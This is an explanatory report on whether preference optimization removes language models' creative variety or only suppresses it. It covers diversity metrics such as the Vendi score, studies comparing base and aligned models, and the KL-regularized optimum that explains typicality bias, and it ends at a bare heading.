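# Whether creative diversity is lost or merely suppressed after preference optimization

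## What alignment training does to variety, and what "lost" and "suppressed" mean

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could answer most creative requests in thousands of ways. But when a commercial model is asked for the same story or joke twenty times, it keeps returning a handful of answers. Researchers call this concentration on a few of the many acceptable answers mode collapse, and it sets in when developers turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. Few researchers doubt that it happens, but they disagree about whether training removed the other answers or the assistant can still produce them, given a suitable request or adjustment.

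### How a model produces text

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. A sampler draws one token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats with the longer text. The probability of a whole story is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.

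Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, describes a model's possible outputs as a tree. The prompt is the root, each possible next token starts a branch, and each text the model could produce is a path from the root to a leaf. Some paths correspond to the assistant that people meet in a chat window, and others to refusals, other personas or gibberish. Variety depends on how the probability is spread over the branches. The default distribution is the spread of answers a model gives when a plain request is sampled many times. Someone who asks once sees only one path, which doesn't show how varied the others are. *Generative AI mode collapse*, an undated overview on the website of the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, gives this as a reason the problem persists, because individual answers look polished and the loss shows only across many of them.

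### The stages of training

A base model has learned only to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The base version of Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, was trained on about six trillion tokens. A base model continues whatever text it is given, so after the line "Write a poem about coffee" it may produce a poem or more exercises for a writing class.

Post-training is everything developers do to a model after pretraining, and an aligned model is one that has been through it. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) describes the sequence of post-training steps for the version of Olmo 3 that reasons in writing before it answers, which gives an idea of the quantities involved.

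Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. Developers train the model to imitate example answers, in this case some 2.3 million written by two other language models. This training raises the probability of each example answer given its prompt. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) points out that if each prompt has one target answer and nothing counteracts this effect, a model scores best by giving that answer a probability of one. So imitation alone can narrow a model before preference optimization begins.

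The next stage, preference optimization, uses judgments of which of two answers is better (about 200,000 pairs for Olmo 3). In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a separate reward model to predict these judgments. They then adjust the language model to make answers with a high predicted reward more probable, subtracting a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same objective but fits the language model directly to the pairs, without a separate reward model.

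Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answer and sets the reward, for instance by running code against tests. Olmo 3 used about 105,000 prompts in this stage. A program cannot check whether a story is good, so any effect RLVR has on fiction is mostly incidental.

Aligned models can write very similar stories when given the same prompt. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) shows three stories that an aligned model wrote when asked for a short story starting with the words "Without a goodbye." In all three, a woman named Elara has vanished, her side of the bed is cold, and a man named Liam is left to wonder why. One version has no note, another has a note on the fridge, and in the third a book lies on the nightstand with a bookmark between pages 107 and 108. Nothing in the prompt called for a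 couple. When asked for several stories at once, with a probability for each, the model wrote about an email from a childhood friend who is moving to Patagonia, the last star in the universe going out, and a disc jockey who collapses behind his turntables. Whether those stories were in the model all along depends on what "in the model" means and on what the longer request contributed.

### Putting a number on variety

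The three Elara stories use different words for much of their length, so a count of shared words makes them look more varied than they are. Most researchers therefore compare meanings. An embedding model converts each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Semantic diversity is usually one minus the mean cosine similarity over all pairs of answers to the same prompt.

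*The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) proposed a measure that is easier to interpret. It is based on the effective number of species used in ecology, which is close to one for a forest with a hundred species if nearly all the trees belong to one of them. The score for n texts is calculated from an n-by-n matrix of their pairwise similarities, with every entry divided by n. The eigenvalues λ of this matrix are never negative and add up to one, so they can be treated as probabilities. The Vendi score is the exponential of their entropy, exp(−Σ λ log λ). It equals 1 when all the texts are identical and n when no two of them have anything in common.

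Zhang and colleagues also asked a model for a joke about coffee five times, and each time it told the one about the coffee that filed a police report because it got mugged. Suppose, for simplicity, that two tellings of the same joke have a similarity of 1 and two different jokes have a similarity of 0. Five samples then score as follows.

| Five sampled jokes | Semantic diversity | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
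| One joke five times | 0 | 1 |
| One joke four times, another once | 0.4 | 1.65 |
| One joke three times, another twice | 0.6 | 1.96 |
| Five different jokes | 1 | 5 |

In the row with one stray joke, the nonzero eigenvalues are 0.8 and 0.2, the shares of the two jokes. The measures diverge when there are many distinct jokes. In a large sample, a model that draws evenly on ten unrelated jokes has a semantic diversity of 0.90, and one that draws evenly on twenty has 0.95, a difference that is easy to overlook. The Vendi score doubles from 10 to 20. Friedman and Dieng criticized average dissimilarity in general for losing sensitivity as the number of distinct items grows.

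Real jokes about coffee all share a topic, so their similarity never falls to zero, and how far it falls depends on the embedding model. Zhang and colleagues used a model from OpenAI and Karouzos and colleagues used an open one, so a diversity of 0.3 in one paper is not comparable to 0.3 in the other. Gibberish can also score very well, and Friedman and Dieng advise pairing their score with a measure of quality. Both scores measure how far apart the answers are, not which answers they are, so an aligned model could recover the base model's score with stories that the base model would hardly ever have written.

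### How the narrowing came to notice

The term "mode collapse" comes from work on generative adversarial networks, image generators of the 2010s, some of which learned to produce only a few kinds of picture. The pseudonymous writer Janus applied it to language models in a 2022 blog post, *Mysteries of mode collapse*, which compared OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-002, an instruction-following version. Asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 repeatedly answered, in nearly the same words, that there is no one answer to this question, and it often gave the next token a probability above 99%. Asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight lean towards 42, while text-davinci-002 gave 97 a markedly higher probability than any other number.

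The habit of attributing the narrowing to preference optimization began with this post, whose title originally gave RLHF as the cause. Janus then learned that text-davinci-002 had never been through RLHF and added a prominent correction. OpenAI had used supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on samples that raters had given top marks. The reply *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023) reported that the collapse was stronger in text-davinci-002 than in a model trained with RLHF, and that RLHF models sometimes produced more varied outputs than base models.

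Janus also asked whether the lost variety could be recovered. In the worst case, Janus suggested, training scrambles the probabilities of sensible and senseless words so that no procedure can separate them again. After looking through the highest-ranked alternatives at individual positions, Janus thought this had usually not happened, because most of the alternatives were still sensible words, though with probabilities close to zero. One prompt, which had the model imitate a Python interpreter, produced a fairly flat spread of random numbers. Janus inspected only one model, and did so by eye, but later researchers have mostly studied the same question with better methods.

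*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) reported the first controlled comparison. The researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, once with SFT alone and once with SFT followed by RLHF, and sampled 16 summaries from each version for each of 500 posts. The RLHF summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning. The two versions did not differ meaningfully on a test of whether the summaries contradicted or implied one another.

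This result is weaker evidence about how alignment affects creativity than people often take it to be. The comparison started from the SFT model, so it did not measure what SFT had already removed from the base model. The task was summarising posts, which leaves far less room for variety than writing a story. When Kirk and colleagues tried the same measures on models that follow general instructions, they saw no meaningful difference. They suspected that the measures work poorly on long answers.

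### Base models at randomness and poetry

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compares the base version of Llama 3.1, Meta's open model, with four aligned versions at each of two sizes (8 and 70 billion parameters). One aligned version is Meta's own, Llama-Instruct. The other three come from an open recipe named Tulu: a version with SFT, a version with DPO, and the full recipe, which also includes reinforcement learning. Since all the versions at each size share a base, differences between them come from post-training.

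The simplest test asked each model for a random integer from 0 to 10 until it had given 1,500 usable answers. The base models' answers were fairly close to an even spread. The aligned models' answers were roughly ten times further from an even spread, or more, and included 7 far too often; Llama-Instruct answered 7 most of the time. But 7 was also the base models' most frequent answer, so post-training seems to have exaggerated an existing bias toward it.

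The aligned models did much better when asked for ten numbers in a row. At 70 billion parameters, three of the four used the eleven numbers more evenly than the base model did, by avoiding repeats. A truly random run of ten most often contains three repetitions, as did runs from the base models, but runs from the aligned models most often contained none. Changing the request therefore changed the spread a great deal without restoring the process that the base model follows.

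The models then played games in which a predictable player loses. In rock-paper-scissors, each model played 500 ten-round games against a program that read the model's probabilities and always played the move that beats its most likely choice. In hide-and-seek, the program searched the hiding place the model was most likely to choose. The scores below are wins minus losses, in percentage points.

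| Model | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0.0 | 0.0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tulu, SFT | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tulu, DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu, full recipe | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

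The base models are the most varied in every column, though still well short of random. The SFT version comes second in three of the four, so both SFT and the later stages may reduce variety.

In a small test of creative writing, West and Potts had the 70-billion-parameter base model, Llama-Instruct and the full Tulu model each write five four-line poems on each of four topics (coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones). Paid annotators made 720 pairwise comparisons, judging originality, pleasantness and preference in separate rounds. The base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics, which would happen about once in 81 tries if the three models were equally likely to win. It wrote the most preferred poem on one topic and never wrote the most pleasant one. Across the poems, preference correlated weakly with pleasantness (rank correlation 0.34) and not at all with originality (−0.08).

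The contest covers only four topics, and because it rewards the best poem out of fifteen, it is evidence of how striking a base model's poems can be. It does not measure mode collapse, which would appear as too little difference among the five poems on one topic. The correlations are still suggestive, because the later stages of training use preference judgments. If annotators do not favour originality when they choose between two poems, training a model on their choices does not reward the model for keeping it.

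West and Potts concluded that alignment erodes abilities that the base model had. Their experiments show that the aligned models do worse when asked in the ordinary way, but the ten-number runs show that asking differently can change the results. "Eroded" could mean either that an ability is gone or that the usual request no longer elicits it.

### What "lost" can mean

"Lost" can't usefully mean "impossible", because by that definition nothing would ever be lost. The exponential of any number is greater than zero, so a softmax gives every token a probability above zero, and the product of such probabilities is also above zero. Even the most collapsed model could therefore produce the Patagonia email. Some samplers discard the least likely tokens before they draw, but anyone who runs the model can change that setting.

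The opposite standard, which counts a text as retained if any prompt can produce it, is equally useless. Nearly any model can copy the Patagonia story when it is pasted into the prompt, and the same is true of any other text, so everything would count as retained. A workable definition has to lie between these two standards and separate three properties that discussions of diversity often confuse.

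One is default frequency, which is how often a kind of text appears when the request does not specify it. Semantic diversity and the Vendi score measure only this when applied to repeated plain requests.

Another property is steerability, the model's ability to produce a given kind of answer when told to. Dierking and colleagues distinguish it from the variety of a model's default answers. In their example, an assistant may suggest recipes with meat or dairy by default but switch easily once told that the user is vegan, so it is still steerable even though its defaults are narrow. Neither property implies the other, but both declined in their experiments, which trained models towards one side of questions about cultural values.

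The remaining property is whether the weights still encode the kind of text at all. Weights might encode something that no known request elicits, so the evidence has to be indirect. Dierking and colleagues tested recognition by describing a point of view and asking the model which of two answers expressed it. A model that recognises the right answer but still gives the other one has kept the knowledge without acting on it, while one that can't recognise the answer may have lost the knowledge. They used two-option questions about everyday decisions, so it is unclear how far the findings apply to plots and jokes, where the possible answers are unlimited.

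A kind of text is suppressed if it is rare in the default distribution but an intervention can bring it out without supplying new content or new weights. It is lost if only new training data or the base model's own weights can bring it back. Both words can apply to the same model, because an intervention may recover only part of the range. A single success under these conditions shows that a kind of text was suppressed. Repeated failures are evidence that it is lost, but they can't prove it, because a request nobody has tried might still work.

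Variety can be lost or suppressed by post-training only if the base model had it, which isn't obvious. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) reports that base models under certain prompts already converge on the answers that aligned models prefer, and that instruction tuning reveals and amplifies this tendency. The lean towards 7 in West and Potts's base models is consistent with that finding.

The definitions also partly resolve an apparent contradiction. Zhang and colleagues maintain that aligned models retain significant diversity and that prompting can release it. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the collapse is in the weights and that changes at the time of use cannot fix it alone. But a collapse can be in the weights and still be mere suppression, because every probability a model computes, including its default distribution, comes from its weights. Karouzos and colleagues switched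 off the written reasoning that some Olmo 3 models produce before they answer, and the variety of the final answers did not recover. That is good evidence that the reasoning format did not cause the collapse. But they did not ask the models for variety, so their experiment does not show whether doing so would have restored it.

### A rule for reading the evidence

Researchers have tried many ways to restore variety, and nearly all of them can report higher diversity scores. Telling suppression from loss requires knowing where the added variety came from. This report therefore counts an intervention as evidence of suppression only if it adds no content or weights from outside the aligned model. Three cases illustrate this rule.

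A prompt that asks for five stories and adds "be varied" names no character, setting or plot. If the disc jockey and the dying star appear, they must have come from the aligned model's weights, with some help from random sampling, and the result counts as evidence that variety was suppressed rather than lost. If all five stories have a character named Elara, that shows only that this phrase failed, and another phrase that supplies no content might do better. The line between prompts that supply content and prompts that don't is not perfectly sharp. "Avoid romance" gives the model a little information about what it would otherwise write, and "set one of them in space" gives it rather more. Earlier answers that stay visible in the conversation don't count as supplied content, since the model wrote them itself.

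Suppose a prompt lists the plots: an email from an old friend, the end of the universe, a death in a nightclub. The stories will differ and the diversity score will rise, but the differences come from the person who wrote the list. A model with no range of its own would score about as well as the list it received. The experiment is a useful test of steerability, because it shows that the model can still write each story when told to, but it doesn't support the claim that the model could have produced these plots without being given them. Details that the list leaves open would be better evidence. If the main characters in all three stories are named Elara, the model has followed instructions but its range is as narrow as before. If the aligned model wrote the list itself, in answer to a request that contained no plots, then the variety came from the model and the result does count as evidence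 of its range.

The last case changes the network itself. A language model is a stack of layers, each with its own weights, and one can overwrite some layers of the aligned model with the corresponding layers of its base model. If the stories then become varied again, by the rule this is no evidence of suppression. The base model's weights are known to produce varied stories, so restoring some of them would have the same effect even if post-training had erased all trace of that variety from the layers it altered. The result can still indicate where in the network the narrowing happened, since restoring some layers will have more effect than restoring others.

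## How much of the base model's variety was worth keeping

Some of the text that disappears after preference optimization was probably not worth having, although "lost" and "suppressed" both imply that it was. When asked for a poem, a base model may drift to another topic or repeat one line until it reaches the length limit, and such outputs raise a diversity score. If post-training only stopped such outputs, there would be nothing to recover, because the model could still write every poem it could before, even though its score had fallen.

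### Several answers gathered into one

For ordinary questions, this may be most of what happens. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) compared the seven-billion-parameter base and chat versions of Llama 2, an older open model from Meta. It used 434 short questions on controversial topics, such as whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's ark, and 50 broader ones, such as who is the greatest woman in history. On the controversial questions, chat answers to the same question overlapped in wording about twice as much as base answers (0.36 against 0.17, where 1 means the same set of words). The chat answers were eleven times as long, and GPT-4 rated them 4.8 out of 5 for helpfulness, against 2.2 for the base answers.

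To find out what the chat model had dropped, the researchers sampled five base answers for every chat answer. GPT-4 rated how helpful each base answer was and, separately, how fully the chat answer covered its content. Few base answers were both helpful and poorly covered, which suggests that alignment discarded little useful information. The poorly covered answers were mostly unhelpful, and one of the paper's examples is a block of computer-readable data.

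Much of the useful content spread across the base model's answers had moved into single answers from the chat model. When GPT-4 sorted the answers to the controversial questions by stance, the base model's were mostly a plain "yes" or "no", so a reader might need several samples to see both sides. The chat model consistently tended to present both sides in one answer. Lake and colleagues describe this as a shift from distributional pluralism, where the range of views is spread across many answers, to Overton pluralism, where one answer sets out the range of reasonable views. A diversity score compares answers with each other, so it drops when they become more alike and doesn't measure the range of views within each one.

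A further experiment tested whether the base model could imitate the chat model. The prompt contained example chat answers and a summary of the chat model's answer to the same question. On the broader questions, the closest of five base answers matched the chat answer about as well as two chat answers matched each other (0.33 against 0.34). This fits the idea that alignment selects from what the base model could already do, although the summary supplied much of the content. The experiment didn't test whether the chat model can still produce the rest of what the base model could, so it can't show whether that variety was suppressed or lost.

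Lake and colleagues tested no fiction, and half of their argument can't apply to it. A single answer can report that some people say yes and others say no, but a story about a childhood friend moving to Patagonia can't also be the story of the last star going out. If the model writes only one, the reader never gets the other. For stories, only the claim that alignment filters out bad text could explain the drop in variety.

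### Counting only what is good

Testing that claim takes a measure that combines variety with quality, and researchers have proposed several.

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) call their measure effective semantic diversity in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*. For stories, a language model judge scores the quality of each story (q) and the similarity of each pair (s) from 0 to 1. The measure is the average of q₁ × q₂ × (1 − s) over pairs, so two very different stories add little to it if either is bad.

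Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, start from a user who reads one answer after another. Two answers count as different only if someone who has seen one would benefit from seeing the other, so a story with the same plot and new names is a repeat. After each answer the user asks for another with probability p, which the researchers set at 0.8. If uᵢ is the quality of answer i on a scale of 1 to 10, and repeats count as zero, then

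utility = (1 − p) / (1 − pᵏ) × Σ pⁱ⁻¹ uᵢ, summed over the k answers.

Later answers count for less because fewer users reach them. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses diversity coverage, which adds up the quality of all the distinct answers and divides by the highest possible total. This measure does not account for answer order or user behavior.

An invented example shows how these measures behave. A base model and an aligned model each write ten stories for one prompt. The base model's stories have nothing in common, but only the fourth and seventh are good (quality 8 out of 10), and the other eight are bad (quality 2). The aligned model's stories are all good (quality 8) but have only four plots among them, which are used four, three, two and one times and first appear in positions 1, 3, 5 and 8. Two stories have a similarity of 1 if they have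 the same plot and 0 otherwise.

| Measure | Base | Aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic diversity | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Vendi score | 10 | 3.6 |
| Distinct good stories | 2 | 4 |
| Effective semantic diversity | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| NoveltyBench utility | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Diversity coverage | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Semantic diversity among good stories only | 1.00 | 0.78 |

The base model scores much higher than the aligned model on raw diversity but has half as many distinct good stories. The combined measures disagree about the size of the aligned model's lead because they weight variety and quality differently. Shypula and colleagues multiply two quality scores together, so doubling the quality of every story quadruples the result, while doubling the differences between stories only doubles it. Liu and colleagues add scores instead, so eight failed stories count as much as two good ones, and the models tie.

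Comparing ten samples from each model also favours the aligned model. Suppose that a fifth of the base model's outputs are good and never repeat a plot, and that the aligned model can produce only four distinct good stories. After twenty samples, each model has produced about four distinct good stories. After a hundred, the base model has produced about twenty and the aligned model still has four. The aligned model has a better yield but a narrower range. "Lost" and "suppressed" are claims about range, but an experiment with a few samples per prompt mostly measures yield.

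### What the combined measures find

Shypula and colleagues first studied computer programs, which can be assessed without a judge. They gave models 108 prompts, each describing an input but no task, and asked for any function that used the input. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned something on every test, and two programs were the same if their outputs always matched. All kinds of post-training raised effective semantic diversity above the base models' level. Among valid programs, the preference-tuned models repeated themselves more than the SFT models did, but they still scored higher on effective semantic diversity because more of their programs were valid, much as in the invented example.

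The story test used 100 prompts from WritingPrompts, a public collection, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. The models include the Llama 3.1 and Tulu versions that West and Potts tested on poems. The scores below, on a scale of 0 to 100, are for a plain request with no examples.

| Model | Quality, 8B | Raw diversity, 8B | Effective diversity, 8B | Quality, 70B | Raw diversity, 70B | Effective diversity, 70B |
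|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 32 | 70 | 9.9 | 56 | 60 | 18.0 |
| Tulu, SFT | 59 | 60 | 19.8 | 68 | 57 | 22.8 |
| Tulu, DPO | 89 | 31 | 18.1 | 90 | 25 | 17.9 |
| Tulu, full recipe | 91 | 25 | 19.0 | 92 | 21 | 16.0 |
| Llama-Instruct | 37 | 48 | 6.0 | 69 | 29 | 11.3 |

At 8 billion parameters, all three Tulu versions have about twice the base model's effective diversity. The larger base model writes better stories, and Tulu's advantage mostly disappears. At that size, the base model ties with the DPO version and beats the full recipe, but it falls behind the full recipe when the prompt includes two examples. Llama-Instruct has lower effective diversity than its base model at both sizes.

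According to the paper's abstract, preference-tuned models also beat SFT models. The paper's statistical tests for stories support this, but its table of raw scores doesn't. In the table's twelve comparisons between an SFT model and a DPO model with the same base and kind of prompt, the DPO model scores higher in six, and both groups average 16.9. On these figures, SFT brought most of the gain in usable variety. Preference optimization then reduced variety and raised quality, and the two changes roughly cancelled out in the score, which counts quality twice.

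NoveltyBench tested twenty aligned models and no base models, so it can't show what post-training removed. It does show that a model with more varied answers isn't necessarily more useful. In ten answers per prompt, the smallest Llama model (1 billion parameters) averaged 6.7 distinct answers and the largest (405 billion) averaged 3.2, yet the largest had the higher utility, 3.4 against 2.8. But a small model's variety can be useful. The 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 gave 5.7 distinct answers and had the highest utility of all the models, 4.6, while the 27-billion version gave 3.0 distinct answers and had a utility of 3.8.

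### Fiction has no wrong answers

Karouzos and colleagues think both sides of this dispute are partly right. On six tasks where a program can check the output, they measured how much of the lost diversity came from removing errors and how much from narrowing among correct answers, and the proportions varied widely from task to task. They could not do the same for stories, because no program can mark a story wrong. The Vendi score of 16 stories fell from 6.9 for the base model to about 2.6 for the aligned ones, while a language-model judge preferred the aligned stories more than 97% of the time. These results would be expected if the missing stories were bad, but also if the judge was biased against unusual stories.

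Some outputs fail in any genre, such as a story that turns into a list of web links halfway through. In other cases, such as an abrupt ending or a narrator who contradicts himself, whether the choice is an error or a technique is a matter of taste. The rubric used by Shypula and colleagues gives equal weight to six criteria. One is originality, but another is control of spelling, grammar and formatting, and a third is plot logic, including a hook, a conflict and a resolution. A good story without a plot would lose marks. Human preferences may be no more reliable as a filter, since they did not track originality in West and Potts's poetry contest.

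The problem is worse if judges share human raters' typicality bias, the tendency to prefer more familiar text when answers are otherwise equally good. NoveltyBench takes its quality scores from a reward model, so the scores reflect the same kind of judgment that preference optimization uses. If a model stopped producing a story because raters found it odd, a judge with the same bias would also give that story a low quality score, and its loss would look like an improvement.

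*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compares ratings of 100 human-written stories and 100 written by five language models, from raters who weren't told which were which. Human readers saw significant differences on only two of eleven qualities, authenticity and elaboration, and rated the machine stories slightly higher on both. A language-model judge preferred the machine stories on all eleven, and it gave every one of them full marks for originality and creativity, so those scores can't separate a fresh machine story from a stale one. The judge's ratings for originality and novelty also fell as perplexity (how unpredictable a story's words are to a model) rose. Human ratings followed the same pattern on most qualities, but only weakly. The study included no base-model stories, but a judge that marks down unpredictable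 text would probably give them low ratings.

*Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) adds reasons for caution about using language models to judge creativity. It reports a correlation of only 0.16 between their scores and those of human reviewers. On a problem-solving task, asking the model judge whether a solution was unconventional, instead of whether it was conventional, changed the model's overall preferences.

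Model judges can still be useful. In *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025), a model's novelty scores helped predict which of two texts expert writers would prefer. Each extra point of novelty multiplied a text's odds of being preferred by 1.88. Judges may be better at comparing two texts than at rating one on its own, and effective semantic diversity depends on ratings of single texts.

Some of the base models' variety in fiction likely came from broken stories, particularly in small models, and the available judges probably overestimate how much. In a better test, experienced readers would separate broken stories from strange ones without saying which they liked.

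### The same score from different stories

Even with a perfect judge of quality, a diversity score would not show which stories a model can write. Suppose the base model draws evenly on four plots: a shipwreck, a trial, a haunted lift and a chess match. An aligned model draws evenly on a breakup, a lost dog, a retirement party and a letter from a grandmother. If the distances between plots are the same in both sets, the two models get the same semantic diversity and Vendi scores, though they have no plot in common. An intervention that expanded an aligned model's range from one plot to the second four would therefore fully restore the base model's score without bringing back any of its stories.

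Distributions with very different shapes can also have the same score. Over a large sample, a model that alternates between two jokes has a semantic diversity of 0.5. A model that produces one joke 71% of the time and never repeats any other has about the same score, despite producing far more distinct jokes, because the chance that two random samples match is 0.71², or about one half. The Vendi score distinguishes these two models because it gives more weight to rare items, but it can't distinguish the two sets of plots.

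Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own work. They can detect that a distribution has narrowed but not which perspectives have gone, and they note that a model could keep a high score while eliminating viewpoints. Identifying the missing perspectives requires comparing the base model's outputs with the aligned model's. Lake and colleagues did this for questions with a coverage rating, which measures whether the aligned model's answer contains each base answer. For fiction, the equivalent would be to look for a story similar to each good base story among the aligned model's, before and after trying to recover the lost variety.

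Determining whether a model can write a particular kind of story takes far more samples than computing a diversity score. If that kind makes up 5% of the model's output, a set of 16 samples will include none of it 44% of the time, so its absence from such a set is weak evidence that the model can't write it.

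## How preference optimization reweights the base model's outputs

The training objective in preference optimization has an exact solution, which is the distribution that a perfectly trained model would have. This distribution shows which answers gain probability, which lose it and whether any disappear, so it helps identify the answers that became rare, which diversity scores can't do.

### The ideal result of training

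RLHF compares the model in training with a fixed copy of itself from before training, the reference model. In practice this is usually the SFT version, though some theoretical papers treat it as the base model. For a single prompt, let π₀(y) be the probability of answer y under the reference model, π(y) its probability after training, and r(y) its reward. Training looks for the π that maximizes

average reward − β × KL(π, π₀).

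The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over answers y drawn from the trained model π. It is zero if π and the original model π₀ assign the same probabilities, and it grows as π gives more probability to answers that were improbable under π₀. The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

Both terms are averages over the trained model's answers, so they combine into one:

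−β × average of [log π(y) − log(π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β))].

The product π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) is not yet a probability, because its values don't add up to one. Dividing by their sum, Z, fixes that and gives a new distribution:

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

The objective now equals β log Z − β × KL(π, π*). Training can't change the first term. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best possible trained model is π*. DPO has the same optimum.

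GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, draw out what this means for any two answers a and b. Z cancels, which leaves

π*(a)/π*(b) = π₀(a)/π₀(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β).

If two jokes earn the same reward, the exponential equals 1 and the ratio of their probabilities doesn't change. Ideal training therefore doesn't narrow the choice among equally rewarded answers, but a tiny difference in reward is enough to narrow it. With a reward gap of 0.1 and a β of 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, the ratio changes by a factor of more than 10⁴³.

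### Raters' taste for the familiar

Why would equally good answers earn different rewards? Zhang and colleagues attribute it to typicality bias. They cite psychological findings that people like what they have met before and judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. They model the reward as

r(y) = u(y) + α log π₀(y),

where u is the answer's true quality and α is the strength of the bias. A base model's probabilities stand in for familiarity, since it learned them from a huge body of ordinary text. Substituting this reward into the formula for π* turns the bias into an exponent:

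π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^γ × exp(u(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

Among answers of equal quality, the second factor is constant, so the optimized distribution over them is the base distribution raised to the power γ and rescaled. Any positive α makes γ greater than one, which moves probability from rare answers to common ones.

To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness score, and computed each answer's average log-probability per token under two large base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. They then used a regression to predict which answer in each pair raters had found more helpful. The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, with standard errors of about 0.07. A one-standard-deviation advantage in typicality multiplied an answer's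 odds of being rated more helpful by 1.42 to 1.47.

In four other preference datasets, five smaller base models assigned the preferred answer a higher probability in 52% to 62% of pairs. This evidence is weaker because the pairs weren't matched for quality, and better answers may be more probable. GPT-4 supplied the judgments in one of the datasets, so the lean toward probable answers isn't purely human.

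The HelpSteer pairs are matched only on correctness, so the two answers can still differ in clarity or completeness. Raters should reward those qualities, which may correlate with typical wording. Correctness also means little for a story. The test suggests that raters moderately prefer familiar text in answers to the questions an assistant usually gets. This preference could plausibly extend to fiction, since West and Potts's annotators didn't favour original poems, but Zhang and colleagues did not measure it there.

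### A worked example

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, γ is 6.7. Suppose a base model knows four equally good jokes about coffee and tells them with the probabilities in the second column.

| Joke | Base model | γ = 2 | γ = 6.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
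| The coffee that got mugged | 40% | 53% | 87% |
| The latte that went to therapy | 30% | 30% | 13% |
| Error 404, coffee not found | 20% | 13% | 0.8% |
| The cold brew on its gap year | 10% | 3% | 0.01% |
| Vendi score, if the jokes have nothing in common | 3.6 | 2.9 | 1.5 |

The cold brew joke falls from one sample in ten to about one in 12,500. With β = 0.01, the lower end of the usual range, γ would be 58, and even the latte joke would appear only about once in 18 million samples.

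These numbers are illustrative. Zhang and colleagues fitted α to log-probabilities averaged over tokens, but the formula needs the log-probability of the whole answer. If every answer is n tokens long, the fitted bias implies an exponent of 1 + α/(nβ). With β = 0.1, the exponent is about 1.3 for a 20-token joke and 1.02 for a 300-token story.

Readers care more about kinds of story than about individual texts, and the exponent of 1.02, small as it looks, describes competition between individual texts. Odds of 1.42 correspond to a reward gap of 0.35. If every story of one kind is one standard deviation more typical than every story of another kind, then at β = 0.1 the ratio of the first kind to the second rises by a factor of about 33. So typicality bias could plausibly cause severe narrowing in long texts too, but the table doesn't estimate how severe.

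### What the formula keeps

Raising probabilities to a power never changes their order, so equally good answers keep the ranking they had under the base model. No answer's probability drops to zero either. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents this as a proof that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse, although the title of GX-Chen and colleagues' paper, which relies on the same formula, suggests the opposite. A nonzero probability can be too small to matter in practice.

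The preserved ratios matter more than the nonzero probabilities because they make the change reversible. Raising the last column of the table to the power 1/6.7 and rescaling it gives 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% again. This requires only the exponent, not the base model's weights. Raising a sampler's temperature doesn't undo the sharpening of whole answers, because it applies a similar operation to each token separately. If typicality bias were the only cause and training were perfect, the missing variety would be suppressed rather than lost. Zhang and colleagues use the theory of typicality bias to argue that prompts can recover variety.

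Even in the ideal case, reversing the reweighting has two limits. When answers differ in quality, the reversal must also divide out the factor exp(u(y)/β), which requires knowing the rewards or the reference model's probabilities. And if the reference model is the SFT version, a perfect reversal restores only the SFT model's range, without recovering anything SFT had already removed from the base model.

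### Is the objective itself at fault?

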